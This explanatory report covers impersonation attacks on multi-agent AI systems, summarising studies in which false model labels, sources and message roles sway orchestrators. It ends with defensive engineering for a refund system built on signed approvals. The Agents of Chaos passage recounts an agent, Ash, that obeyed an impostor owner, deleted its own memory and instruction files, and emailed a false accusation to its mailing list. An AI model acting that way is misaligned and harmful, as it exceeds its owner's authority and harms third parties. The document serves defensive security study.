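The two Kimi models have the highest captured authority rates and the lowest harm scores. This is possible because the harm score covers all valid runs, while the captured authority rate covers only runs with contradicting evidence. An orchestrator can also adopt risky advice without causing harm. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score doesn't show that an orchestrator gave authority to the right subagent.

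The rates for individual systems are less certain than the average because some may be based on only a few dozen runs. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which authority persisted after contradiction, an average of fewer than 50 per system.

In the OpenCode systems, contradicting evidence did not reach the orchestrator in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

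Even when all four were consulted, good advice often had no effect. When one subagent recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Consulting all four subagents reduced the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5% of tasks in which at least one response was unsafe. But the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only five percentage points. One reason may be that the extra responses also added support for the risky advice. The share of tasks with evidence in its favour rose from 39.0% to 64.5%, while the share with evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%.

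The timing of the orchestrator's correction made a large difference. With all four subagents consulted, the risk reached the final state in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. Similarly, the Approver's objection to a refund is of little use after the shop has sent the money.

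### What the false labels changed

Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response, from 25.9% to 74.6% of tasks. Later decisions changed less. The share of tasks in which the risky subagent received work rose from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share in which its response governed execution rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

Swapping two subagents' model names had a similar effect, raising the risky subagent's share of the work from 64.2% to 79.1%. False tier labels mainly affected the order of calls. With false labels, the orchestrator called the risky subagent first in 33.9% of tasks, compared with 12.3% with true ones.

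Some of these differences may come from the models rather than their labels. Mao and colleagues use three pairs of runs to illustrate the effect of a label, but the group of models also changes within each pair. The full benchmark probably has the same weakness. Seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three consultation rules already make 63 combinations, so each scenario has only one task, with one group of models, for each combination.

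Unlike the experiment with false Agent Cards, TrustFork tracks the orchestrator's choice through to the final action, but it separates the effect of the label from that of the model less clearly.

### The same content under different labels

Other researchers have isolated the effect of a label by attaching different labels to the same content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They identified the sites each model preferred or avoided, then took pairs of results that met the same requirements and swapped their displayed sites.

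In shopping, every model chose the same product more often when it appeared to come from a preferred site. The difference ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama-4-Maverick. Every model showed a smaller difference when choosing papers than when choosing products, and every model except GPT-5.4-nano also showed a smaller difference when choosing hotels. The smallest was 2.5 points, for Llama-4-Scout choosing hotels.

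A model's preference for a source could also outweigh the quality of a result. Song and colleagues compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases in which the model chose only one of them. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse result 2% of the time.

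Training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on examples in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70% to 75% of tests where both products were equally good. If orchestrators have similarly learned that a well-known model usually gives better answers, an attacker can exploit this by using that model's name.

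An impersonator may not need to copy a name exactly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) finds that models give similar preference to a source's brand name, web address and social media account if these look alike, and warns that attackers could use this to impersonate brands. When the forms differ, the preference can disappear. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, so it was responding partly to how the name looked and not only to the organisation.

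Labels also affect how models rate each other's work. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged blog posts. The label "Claude" raised the scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post.

A label can affect a model's ratings without naming a specific model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate selections of story ideas from 1 to 7. Selections labelled "your own" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten models gave higher ratings to selections labelled "your own". The effect is modest, but it is in the same direction as the effect of TrustFork's family labels, which also present another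 agent as being like the model itself.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a bias in favour of human authors. AI models chose AI-written text 49.7% of the time when it had no label, 39.6% when it was correctly labelled as AI-written and 62.7% when the label falsely credited a human.

This bias could affect TrustFork's own results, because an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. Its input left out the labels when it rated the subagents' responses, but included them when it judged who had received authority. It was instructed not to replace evidence with a model's reputation. In a sample of 96 runs, its judgments of whether the risky subagent had captured authority matched those of human experts 92.7% of the time. That is reasonably good, but the sample is too small to rule out errors that depend on the label.

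### The same claim under different message roles

A message's role is also a label, and it affects whether a model questions the message's content. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false statement, such as a wrong multiplication, into a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the statement word for word in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory in a system message.

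The models explicitly rejected the error far more often when it seemed to come from outside. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected a false statement in a maths problem when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 60% of cases when a user message repeated it and in 87% when the memory block repeated it. A tool result made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93% with either a user message or the memory block. The rate rose significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model and subject, by between 23 and 93 percentage points.

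Each combination had only 30 cases, and the models are now old. Unlike the comparison version, the outside versions repeated the statement, so some of the improvement may come from the models seeing it twice. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error.

The result suggests a risk for frameworks that pass on other agents' answers as assistant messages, as LangChain does. The Payer's model may treat the Approver's mistake as its own earlier output and be less likely to challenge it. Chen and colleagues tested a model's own reasoning, not messages from other agents, so this risk still needs a direct test.

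By default, the models in their study accepted a false statement from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust the statement without checking it removed this resistance. A developer could do the same by telling the Payer to accept whatever the Approver says, which would help a false Approver.

The effect of an attacker's instructions also depends on where they appear. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten models identical malicious text in different places. General-purpose models were much less likely to follow it in a tool's description than in a user message, but the difference was smaller for models built for agent work. All else being equal, text in a tool's description had more influence than the same text in a tool's output. This gives some support for returning another agent's answer as a tool result, where a model is more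 likely to treat it as information.

That protection depends on the model recognising the role correctly. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), models determine a message's role from the markers around it and from its style and meaning. For instance, a short instruction looks like a user message, and structured data looks like a tool result. Text that imitates both the markers and the typical content of another role generally fools them.

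### Hiding, proving and checking identities

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, using Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator in all three agent programs.

Anonymisation replaces the subagents' descriptions with neutral letters and removes the names of models, companies, families and tiers from their responses. The program still tracks which model is which, so it can deliver the work correctly.

Attestation keeps the identities visible but verifies them. The program checks each subagent's actual model against a trusted list, gives the orchestrator the confirmed identity and rejects any mismatch.

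Verification before action blocks a subagent from changing anything until it has made a fresh, read-only check of the evidence. The subagent must check again before each further change.

The table shows two of the eight scores that Mao and colleagues measured, one for failing to notice risks and one for harm in the final state. Lower scores are better. The last column counts how many of the 24 scores, eight for each program, were better than with no defence.

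| Defence | Missed risks, OpenCode | Missed risks, OpenClaw | Missed risks, Pi | Harm, OpenCode | Harm, OpenClaw | Harm, Pi | Scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 25.7 | 23.1 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | – |
| Anonymisation | 16.0 | 19.5 | 14.0 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 20 of 24 |
| Attestation | 20.6 | 26.6 | 15.1 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11 of 24 |
| Verification | 13.4 | 32.0 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 14 of 24 |

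Anonymisation helped most consistently because it removes the misleading information, so the orchestrator has to choose based on the task and the responses. Harm fell in OpenClaw but rose slightly in the other two programs, so the evidence that anonymisation prevents damage is weak. Mao and colleagues don't report the captured authority rate for any of the defences.

Attestation raised the harm score in every program, though only by 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the identity cue and makes it more credible. It also can't detect the danger in these tasks, which comes from a subagent's private instruction. A subagent with a bad instruction passes the check if it runs on the model named in its label.

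Verification worked much better in OpenCode and Pi than in OpenClaw, where six of the eight scores got worse. Mao and colleagues attribute this to OpenClaw returning too little evidence to the orchestrator, which received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks. Another weakness is that the check takes place in the session of the subagent that is about to act, so a risky subagent may be able to read a file and then continue as planned.

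The defences also made tasks slower. In OpenCode, the average task took 153 seconds without a defence, 270 with anonymisation, 266 with attestation and 341 with verification.

#### Other evidence for hiding labels

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found a larger effect in debates, where several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On a general knowledge test, Qwen-32B agents that disagreed with a peer switched to the peer's answer more often than they kept their own, by 60.8 percentage points. The gap fell to 2.4 points when the researchers removed the labels that showed which answer was the agent's own.

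They explain this with a model in which an agent treats each answer as evidence, giving its own previous answer the weight *w*<sub>self</sub> and its peer's answer the weight *w*<sub>peer</sub>. The gap between switching and keeping is then proportional to the sum of two terms, the difference in the agent's prior belief in the two answers and *w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>self</sub>. Without labels, the agent can't tell which answer is its own, so the weights have to be equal and the second term is zero. If the agents are identical, the first term averages out to zero, which fits the small gap that remained.

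Telling a model to disregard a source works less well than hiding the source from it. Khan and colleagues found such instructions largely ineffective. Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices. This changed how often the models chose the preferred shop by at most 1.3 percentage points.

The Payer has to distinguish the Approver's answers from other answers, so the refund shop can't hide every identity. But the Payer doesn't need information about which company made the Approver's model. The shop can remove that information from what the Payer's model reads, while the shop's code keeps track of which agent gave the answer.

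### A false owner in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, describes an agent called Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Ash used the Discord user ID to recognise someone posing as Chris in one channel, but accepted the same person's false display name in a new channel.

The attacker, another researcher, had first asked Ash repeatedly for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused them and replied that such requests should go to Chris. When the researcher then took the name "Chris" in the same channel, Ash could compare the user ID with the one from the earlier exchange.

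This check depended on the conversation in that channel. In the new private channel, Ash could no longer see the earlier exchange or its warnings about this person. The user ID was the same, but Ash didn't check it against anything. No rule outside the model stopped the impostor in this set-up either.

The suggested fix is to put the owner's user ID in Ash's standing instructions, which OpenClaw adds to the model's input on every turn. But Ash could edit the files that contain those instructions. In the private channel, the false Chris got it to delete the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and to accept new instructions about who was in charge. An attacker who deceived Ash once could therefore get it to replace the stored ID, unless the program kept the ID where the agent couldn't change it.

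A researcher later used the same method to tell Ash about an invented emergency involving a named person, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash sent the accusation to its entire mailing list. The recipients couldn't have detected the deception by checking the sender, because the email came from Ash.

The study doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them succeeded by using a new channel. In another test, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of an attack that used invented administrator tags, replying that fake tags don't grant authority, although Ash accepted a much simpler impersonation.

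Agents in the study also confused identities without anyone deceiving them. One read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare the two copies.

In another case, two agents correctly rejected a fraudulent email that said their owner's Discord account was compromised. But they checked the claim by asking that same account to confirm that it was safe. If the account had been compromised, the attacker could have given them the answer they expected.

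## Hardening a multi-agent system against impersonation

A developer can harden the refund system in stages, first by changing the code, then by giving each agent its own process and credential, and finally by signing each approval. The goal at every stage is to make a payment depend on something code can check, not on a model's inference about who approved it.

### Changes inside one process

The developer should hard-code the names of the Planner, the Approver and the Payer, and make the program exit at startup if any two names match when case and extra spaces are ignored. No name should come from a web form, a model's output or a supplier's settings.

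The program should also record which agent sent each answer. A small wrapper function can call each agent and store its answer under the name of the agent it called, overwriting any name the agent supplied. This stops a custom agent in LangGraph, AutoGen or Semantic Kernel from passing off its answer as the Approver's just by changing the label. The wrapper can also leave out which company's model each agent runs on, since hiding such cues made orchestrators miss fewer risks in the TrustFork experiments.

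A tool should log the caller that the wrapper recorded, not a name in the call's arguments. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attack in which one agent calls a sensitive tool under another agent's name, so that investigators can't tell which of the two the attacker compromised.

The most useful change is to keep approvals separate from the conversation. The Approver returns its decision in a separate field with two permitted values, and the wrapper writes the order number, amount, decision, agent's name and time to a database. A quotation containing the word "approved" then can't count as an approval.

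The payment tool takes only an order number. It looks up the record, checks that the Approver approved the payment, and takes the amount from the record instead of from the Payer's model. It marks the record as used before it pays, so a second call for the same order fails. If a false approval in a complaint leads the Payer's model to call the tool, the call fails because there is no record.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* similarly recommends rules at each tool that block calls from agents without permission, even if those agents can reach the tool. AWS also warns developers not to trust every internal agent by default. All four frameworks trust agents in the same process this way.

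With these changes, an attacker who controls only text can't forge an approval, no matter which name tag or transcript format the text imitates. An attacker who has taken over the Planner's model can't either, because the wrapper stores everything that model writes under the Planner's name. Both attackers can still try to persuade the Approver to say yes. In Microsoft Agent Framework, FIDES labels could add a check on untrusted text.

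Hostile code in the process is as dangerous as before, because it can still write a false record to the database or take the payment key from memory. The code of an agent that the shop bought from a supplier can do the same. An attacker elsewhere on the network cannot send the agents messages as long as they accept none from other machines, but this stage adds no protection if that changes.

A database lookup is very quick compared with a model call, so most of the added time is the developer's. The system also becomes less flexible. If a customer wants a refund split between two cards and the record has room for only one, a person has to handle the case.

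### A process and a credential for each agent

Running the Approver and the Payer in separate processes, each under its own user account or in its own container, prevents code in the Planner's process from reading the payment key. Access to the approval database must also be restricted so that only the Approver's process can add approvals. Each process then has to prove which agent it runs.

A fixed API key is poor proof of an agent's identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls such keys an antipattern because anyone who copies one can use it, it doesn't identify an agent, and it usually stays valid for a long time. The paper recommends giving each agent exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet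 protocols, and its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

#### How SPIFFE issues an identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used way to do this for any running program. Each identifier consists of a trust domain, such as shop.example, and a path, such as /approver. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, could issue the Approver's identity as follows.

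1. The Approver's process starts and asks SPIRE for an identity.
2. SPIRE collects evidence about the process from the platform, such as which container or user account it runs in.
3. SPIRE compares the evidence with rules that the shop's administrators wrote.
4. If the evidence matches, SPIRE issues a certificate that contains the identifier, along with a new private key. It replaces both before the certificate expires.

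The Approver and the Payer then connect with mutual TLS, so each proves that it has the private key for its certificate. The Payer also has to check that the identifier in the certificate is the Approver's, because the Planner has a valid certificate from the same shop. A Payer that accepted any valid certificate would accept the Planner as the Approver.

If certificates last an hour and an attacker steals a key ten minutes after SPIRE issues it, the key works for another 50 minutes at most. Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to cancelling credentials one by one. AWS asks for both in *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities*, so that an organization can cut off a compromised agent within minutes. For an agent that can send money, 50 minutes is long enough to justify AWS's stricter advice.

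A drawback of a readable path is that it can be reassigned. If the shop removes the Approver and later gives /approver to a different agent, the new agent inherits any permissions still attached to that path. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, avoids this with an opaque identifier that nobody can reassign.

A common identifier also helps when agents come from different frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that *N* frameworks need *N*(*N* − 1) translations between their ways of defining identity, one in each direction for every pair, and that attackers can exploit mistakes in any of them. LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Semantic Kernel would need 12 translations. If the shop instead maps each framework's local names to SPIFFE identifiers, it needs only four mappings.

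The program should keep all credentials away from the model. Kasselman and colleagues require this because injected text could make a model reveal or misuse any secret it can read. The Payer's model can request a payment, but the tool's code should fetch the credential and make the call.

This stage stops a stranger on the network, who has no certificate. It also stops hostile code in the Planner's process from posing as the Approver. AutoGen's distributed runtime can't prevent that, even behind a proxy that checks certificates, because it lets the calling code name the sender. This stage doesn't help if the hostile code runs in the Approver's process, where it can use the Approver's key, or in the Payer's, where it can pay directly.

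The shop now has to run a service that issues certificates, and if renewal fails, refunds stop. AWS warns that organizations managing certificates by hand suffer outages when certificates expire. The issuing service also becomes a target, since anyone who controls it can create a second Approver with a valid certificate.

#### Keeping the user and the agent in one token

Suppose a customer asks about order 1001 and the Payer has to fetch it from another of the shop's services. If the Payer uses only its own credential, the service will return any customer's order, so injected text could make the Payer a confused deputy. If the Payer uses the customer's login, the service can't distinguish the agent from the customer.

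OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account, lets a token identify both the user and the agent. In the format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the `sub` field identifies the user and `client_id` identifies the agent. The service has to check both fields, and should return order 1001 only if the order belongs to that customer and the Payer agent is allowed to read orders.

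When the service needs data from another service, it should not forward the token, because any recipient could reuse it. It can instead use token exchange, presenting the token to an authorization server and receiving a new one for the next recipient. For a chain of services inside one company, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, which also fix transaction details such as the amount. An attacker who found a transaction token for a €40 refund in a log could not use it to request €400.

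*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives the general reason for this. The confused deputy risk persists whenever agents delegate through several steps, so the request should carry an explicit chain of authority instead of relying on the credentials each process already has. Nguyen and colleagues describe the opposite situation in Semantic Kernel, where if one plugin calls a second and the second calls a third, the outside service receives only the kernel's identity.

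The same approach can preserve the requester's identity between companies, which A2A doesn't do by itself. The shop's agent exchanges its token for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the other company's authorization server and receives a token that works there. Both companies must agree on this in advance, and their servers must support it.

#### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft offers a commercial version of this in Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* dates the service's general release to around May 1, 2026. Each agent has its own identity but no credential. The credential belongs to a blueprint, a template from which a developer can create many agent identities. According to Microsoft, the blueprint uses this credential to obtain tokens for all of them.

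Suppose an employee uses the shop's web application to ask an agent about an order. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how to obtain a token for the order service in five steps.

1. The employee signs in to the web application, which receives a user token.
2. The application sends the user token to the agent's blueprint.
3. The blueprint proves its own identity to Entra and specifies which of its agents it is acting for. Entra returns a second token, called T1.
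4. The agent identity sends Entra both the user token and T1, and asks for access to the order service.
5. Entra checks both tokens and returns a new one for the order service.

In the last step, Entra checks that the user token was meant for this blueprint, that T1 belongs to the same blueprint, and that T1 names the agent making the request. An attacker who stole the employee's token for another service, such as Microsoft Graph, could not use it here. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes a shorter process for an agent that works without a user, in which the agent sends Entra only T1.

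This separation is weaker if the Planner and the Payer share a blueprint, because any code that can use the blueprint's credential can request T1 for either agent. Agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint, so the Planner could gain permission to make payments. The shop should create a separate blueprint for each of the three agents and let only that agent's process use the blueprint's credential.

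Separate blueprints also make the logs clearer. In the exchange above, the agent identity requests the final token, but Microsoft says that user-delegation tokens name the blueprint as the acting party. If all three agents shared a blueprint and the order service logged only that, an investigator couldn't tell which agent had acted. Developers should inspect a real token to see which identity it contains.

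Microsoft prefers a managed identity for the blueprint's own credential, since Azure rotates the underlying credentials automatically, and advises against client secrets (passwords) in production. It also recommends its ready-made libraries, because developers can easily make mistakes when they write the token exchange themselves. One drawback of following this advice is greater dependence on Microsoft.

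### Signing each approval

Mutual TLS authenticates only the two ends of a connection, so the Payer cannot use it to confirm that the Approver wrote a decision that arrived through a queue, the Planner, or a proxy that terminates TLS. If the Approver signs the decision itself, the Payer can still verify that signature.

The shop may not need to sign every message. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, TLS and authentication are typically sufficient when agents communicate directly within one trust zone (a group of systems with similar privileges). It recommends signatures when a message crosses zones or passes through a queue, or when the recipient needs proof of which agent sent it. A payment approval needs that proof wherever the agents run.

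#### What the Approver signs

Because a signed "yes" would fit any refund, the Approver should sign six fields that tie the decision to one refund and one use.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | approver | Another agent's signature counting as the Approver's |
| Recipient | payer | Use of the message with a different agent |
| Task | refund-1001 | Use of the approval for another refund |
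| Content hash | Hash of "order 1001, €40.00, approved" | A change to the amount or the decision |
| Nonce | 7f3a (shortened) | A second use of the same message |
| Expiry | 10:05:00 | Use long after the decision |

A hash is a short value calculated from the content, and any change to the content gives a different hash. A nonce is a random value that the Approver uses only once. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the Approver calculates

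*h* = SHA-256(content)

*s* = Sign(*private key*<sub>Approver</sub>, encode(sender, recipient, task, *h*, nonce, expiry))

and sends the content, the six fields and the signature *s*. Anyone with the Approver's public key can check *s*, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

The encode function turns the fields into bytes and must preserve the boundaries between them. If a program joined order number 1001 and amount 40 directly, it would get 100140, the same result as for order 100 and amount 140. A signature on one order could then be accepted for the other. The program must also preserve these boundaries when it encodes the content for hashing.

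Developers can use existing formats. Kasselman and colleagues describe signed proof tokens that include the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier, which serves as the nonce. They also describe a standard for signing parts of a web request, including a hash of its content. NHIMG, an industry group for machine identities, recommends tying each signed handoff between agents to a task, a caller, a recipient and a time limit.

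#### How the Payer verifies it

Code in the payment tool should verify the approval, because injected text could persuade the Payer's model to skip a check.

1. Take the Approver's public key from the tool's own settings, never from the message. The same rule applies to signed Agent Cards.
2. Verify the signature over the six fields.
3. Check that the sender is "approver", the recipient is "payer" and the task is the refund in question.
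4. Check that the message has not expired.
5. Hash the received content and compare the result with the signed hash.
6. Check that the decision is "approved" and that the order number and amount agree with the shop's records.
7. Add the nonce to the list of used nonces, and reject the message if the nonce is already there.
8. Pay the approved amount.

The database should search for the nonce and add it in a single operation. Otherwise, if two copies of a message arrive together, both could pass the check. The nonce step comes after the signature check so that an attacker can't fill the list with invented values. If the program crashes between steps 7 and 8, the refund stays unpaid until someone looks into it, which is a smaller problem than paying twice.

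#### One accepted and one replayed message

The Approver signs the example message at 10:00:00, and it reaches the Payer two seconds later. The signature is valid, the names and the task are right, the message expires in 4 minutes and 58 seconds, the hashes match, and the order was for €40. Nonce 7f3a isn't on the list, so the tool adds it and pays €40.

An attacker on the network has recorded the message and sends the same bytes again at 10:03:00. The signature is still valid, and the message hasn't expired. Steps 1 to 6 succeed, but at step 7 the tool finds 7f3a on the list and rejects the message.

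If the attacker changes the nonce, the signature check fails. If the attacker changes the amount to €400, the hash no longer matches, and replacing the hash makes the signature check fail. If the attacker waits until 10:06:00, the message fails at step 4, so the tool can delete each nonce shortly after its message expires, to allow for clocks that disagree.

The replay could still succeed if the shop ran two copies of the Payer with separate lists, because the second copy's list wouldn't contain the nonce. The copies need a shared list or different recipient names. The nonce also doesn't stop the Approver from approving the same refund in two separate messages, so the payment tool has to check how much the shop has already refunded for the order.

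#### Who is stopped, and at what cost

Signatures stop the Planner from altering or inventing an approval that it forwards to the Payer, even if an attacker controls the Planner's code. They also stop a network attacker from replaying a genuine approval. An attacker who controls only text gains nothing from imitating a signature. Code inside the Approver's process can still use the Approver's key, and code inside the Payer's process can still skip the checks.

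The shop can keep the private key in a key management service, so that code in the Approver's process can request signatures but can't copy the key. AWS recommends its own service, KMS, for signing and verification. With KMS, each approval needs a call to the service, and someone has to manage the keys and watch for unusual use, such as a signing request from an agent that should only verify.

AWS recommends separate keys for each trust zone, which limits the damage if one leaks. The refund system needs more than this, because if the Planner and the Approver are in the same zone and sign with the same key, the signature proves only that one of them sent the message. The Approver needs its own key, and only the Approver's process should have permission to use it.

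### When the real Approver is wrong

If injected text causes the Approver to approve a false claim, the Approver signs the approval and it passes every authentication check. Stronger authentication could make matters worse if developers remove other checks because they trust the signature.

One remedy is to give the same subtask to several agents and combine their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies systems in which a manager agent does this. It assumes that an attacker controls some of the agents, for example because a supplier provided them. These agents don't need to impersonate anyone, because they have a genuine role in the system.

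The attack improves its false answers in rounds. In each round, one model writes several candidates, a copy of the manager combines each with the honest answers, and a third model evaluates the result and suggests changes. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases against existing ways of combining answers.

Wang and colleagues then designed SecMAS, a rule that selects one answer instead of asking a model to combine them all. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar each pair of answers is. It then scores each answer by its similarity to a sufficiently large subset of the others and selects the one with the highest score. If most of the agents are honest, their answers should resemble each other more than they resemble the attacker's. SecMAS resisted every attack tested, including versions designed to defeat it, and was about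 as useful as other rules when there was no attack.

The refund shop could run three Approvers and pay only if at least two agree. Because each vote is a yes or no, code can count the votes without measuring how similar the answers are. This helps if an attacker controls one Approver, but much less if all three run the same model and read the same complaint, because text that deceives one may deceive the others. Running three Approvers also triples the cost of each decision.

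Limits in the payment tool restrict the damage without anyone having to decide whether a request is genuine. The shop could cap each refund and the daily total, and send larger refunds to a person for approval. That person's answer also needs protection. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a click on a confirmation window isn't enough by itself, and require the agent to obtain a matching permission from the authorization server.

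Busy staff may stop checking requests. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that some systems carry out a request if nobody responds in time. An attacker can submit a request to such a system on Friday with a two-hour limit and have it approved before anyone returns on Monday. The refund system should refuse a payment if nobody approves it in time.

### Guidance from OWASP, AWS, the IETF and NIST

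OWASP, a software security nonprofit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. Two of the ten risks directly concern impersonation. In Palo Alto Networks' summary, ASI03 covers agents that misuse identities and privileges, including by impersonating other agents through stored credentials or inherited roles. ASI07 covers insecure communication between agents, including changed and replayed messages.

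OWASP states in its announcement of the list that spoofed messages between agents have "misdirected entire clusters". It names an incident for several other risks, such as EchoLeak for hijacked goals, but none for spoofed messages. The list is therefore better evidence that experts take the risk seriously than that attackers commonly exploit it.

The security company Aikido lists four remedies for ASI07: mutual TLS, signed messages, replay protection, and authentication when agents discover each other. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* adds that agents should accept only a particular protocol version, so that an attacker cannot move them to a weaker one. PointGuard AI sells a product that provides these protections.

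AWS gives the most practical instructions, though mostly for its own products. It tells developers to accept A2A connections only from coordinators whose Agent Cards match the expected identity. Anyone can copy a card, so the agent also has to check the caller's credential, as AWS recommends elsewhere.

The IETF draft explains how existing standards fit together and applies to any supplier's products, but it isn't a standard. According to the IETF's page for the draft, a working group on the identities of running programs had adopted it and replaced it with a new draft by September 9, 2026. Anyone who builds on the July version should expect changes.

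NIST has progressed more slowly. In February, Booth and colleagues listed OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM (a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems) and NGAC (a standard for detailed access rules) as candidates for its planned project. They left open how to issue, replace and cancel agents' keys, and how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses to their paper.

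In November, the NCCoE page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the NIST centre's project as collecting comments, with a summary of the responses available. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to use in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST also plans security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. As of October 20, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

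AWS and Kasselman et al. agree that agents should not share fixed keys and that both sides of a connection should authenticate. This advice fits separate programs better than the single process in which developers often run LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI or Semantic Kernel. The IETF draft defines an agent as a workload, a running program with its own identity. Three agents in one process share a workload, so a certificate for that process can't be used to tell the Approver from the Planner. The developer has to run them in separate processes first or rely on the code changes described above.

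#### How 16 sets of guidance scored

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security guidance documents and lists of risks. They scored each on a three-point scale against 193 threats in nine categories, including identity and provenance (where a message or action came from). They expected a satisfactory document to average at least 2.

None of the 16 documents covered most of the threats in identity and provenance, or in any other category. The two lowest average scores were 1.231 for non-determinism and 1.340 for data leakage, so identity and provenance averaged above 1.340.

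The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage. This seems to conflict with the finding that no document covered most of any category, but the percentage is probably the average score divided by the maximum of 3. If so, OWASP averaged 1.96, just below the expected minimum, and a document that covered no threats would still get 33%.

The identity category also covers more than protection against impersonation. It includes impersonation across frameworks, malicious agents in trusted CrewAI roles and forged names in tool logs, but also many ways to run up a victim's computing costs. A document could lose points for ignoring those costs even if it gives good advice on credentials.

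Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats, and a certified specialist reviewed them before the list was reduced. The scores measure whether a document addresses these threats, not whether a system that follows it is safer. They can help find gaps in a document, but a small difference between two documents' scores means little.

### Tested and untested measures

Researchers have tested only some of these measures in systems of agents.

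| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the answer closest to the others (SecMAS) | Attacks by malicious members of a group | Resisted every attack tested |
| Hiding the names of models and companies | TrustFork, with one orchestrator model | Improved 20 of 24 scores, but harm fell in only one of three programs |
| Confirming which model each agent uses | TrustFork, with one orchestrator model | Improved 11 of 24 scores, and harm rose in all three programs |
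| Refusing tools with duplicate names | Attacks through MCP servers | Blocked the false tool in 14 scenarios |
| Checking who owns an A2A conversation | Mathematical model | The attack no longer worked |

AWS and Kasselman et al. recommend separate credentials, SPIFFE, token exchange and signatures, but don't report how many impersonations these measures prevent in agent systems. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* similarly repeats six principles from a software consultancy, including authentication and data integrity. The record of approvals and the checks in the payment tool also have not been tested directly against false agent identities.

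This matters less for signatures than for advice that depends on a model's behaviour. Code rejects a message with an invalid signature every time, however persuasive its text, and organizations have long used the same cryptography in other software. However, a developer can still build it in incorrectly.

The shop can test that before making real payments. It can send the Payer an approval without a signature, one signed by the Planner, one meant for another agent, one with a different amount, an expired one, and the same valid approval twice. The Payer should make exactly one payment.
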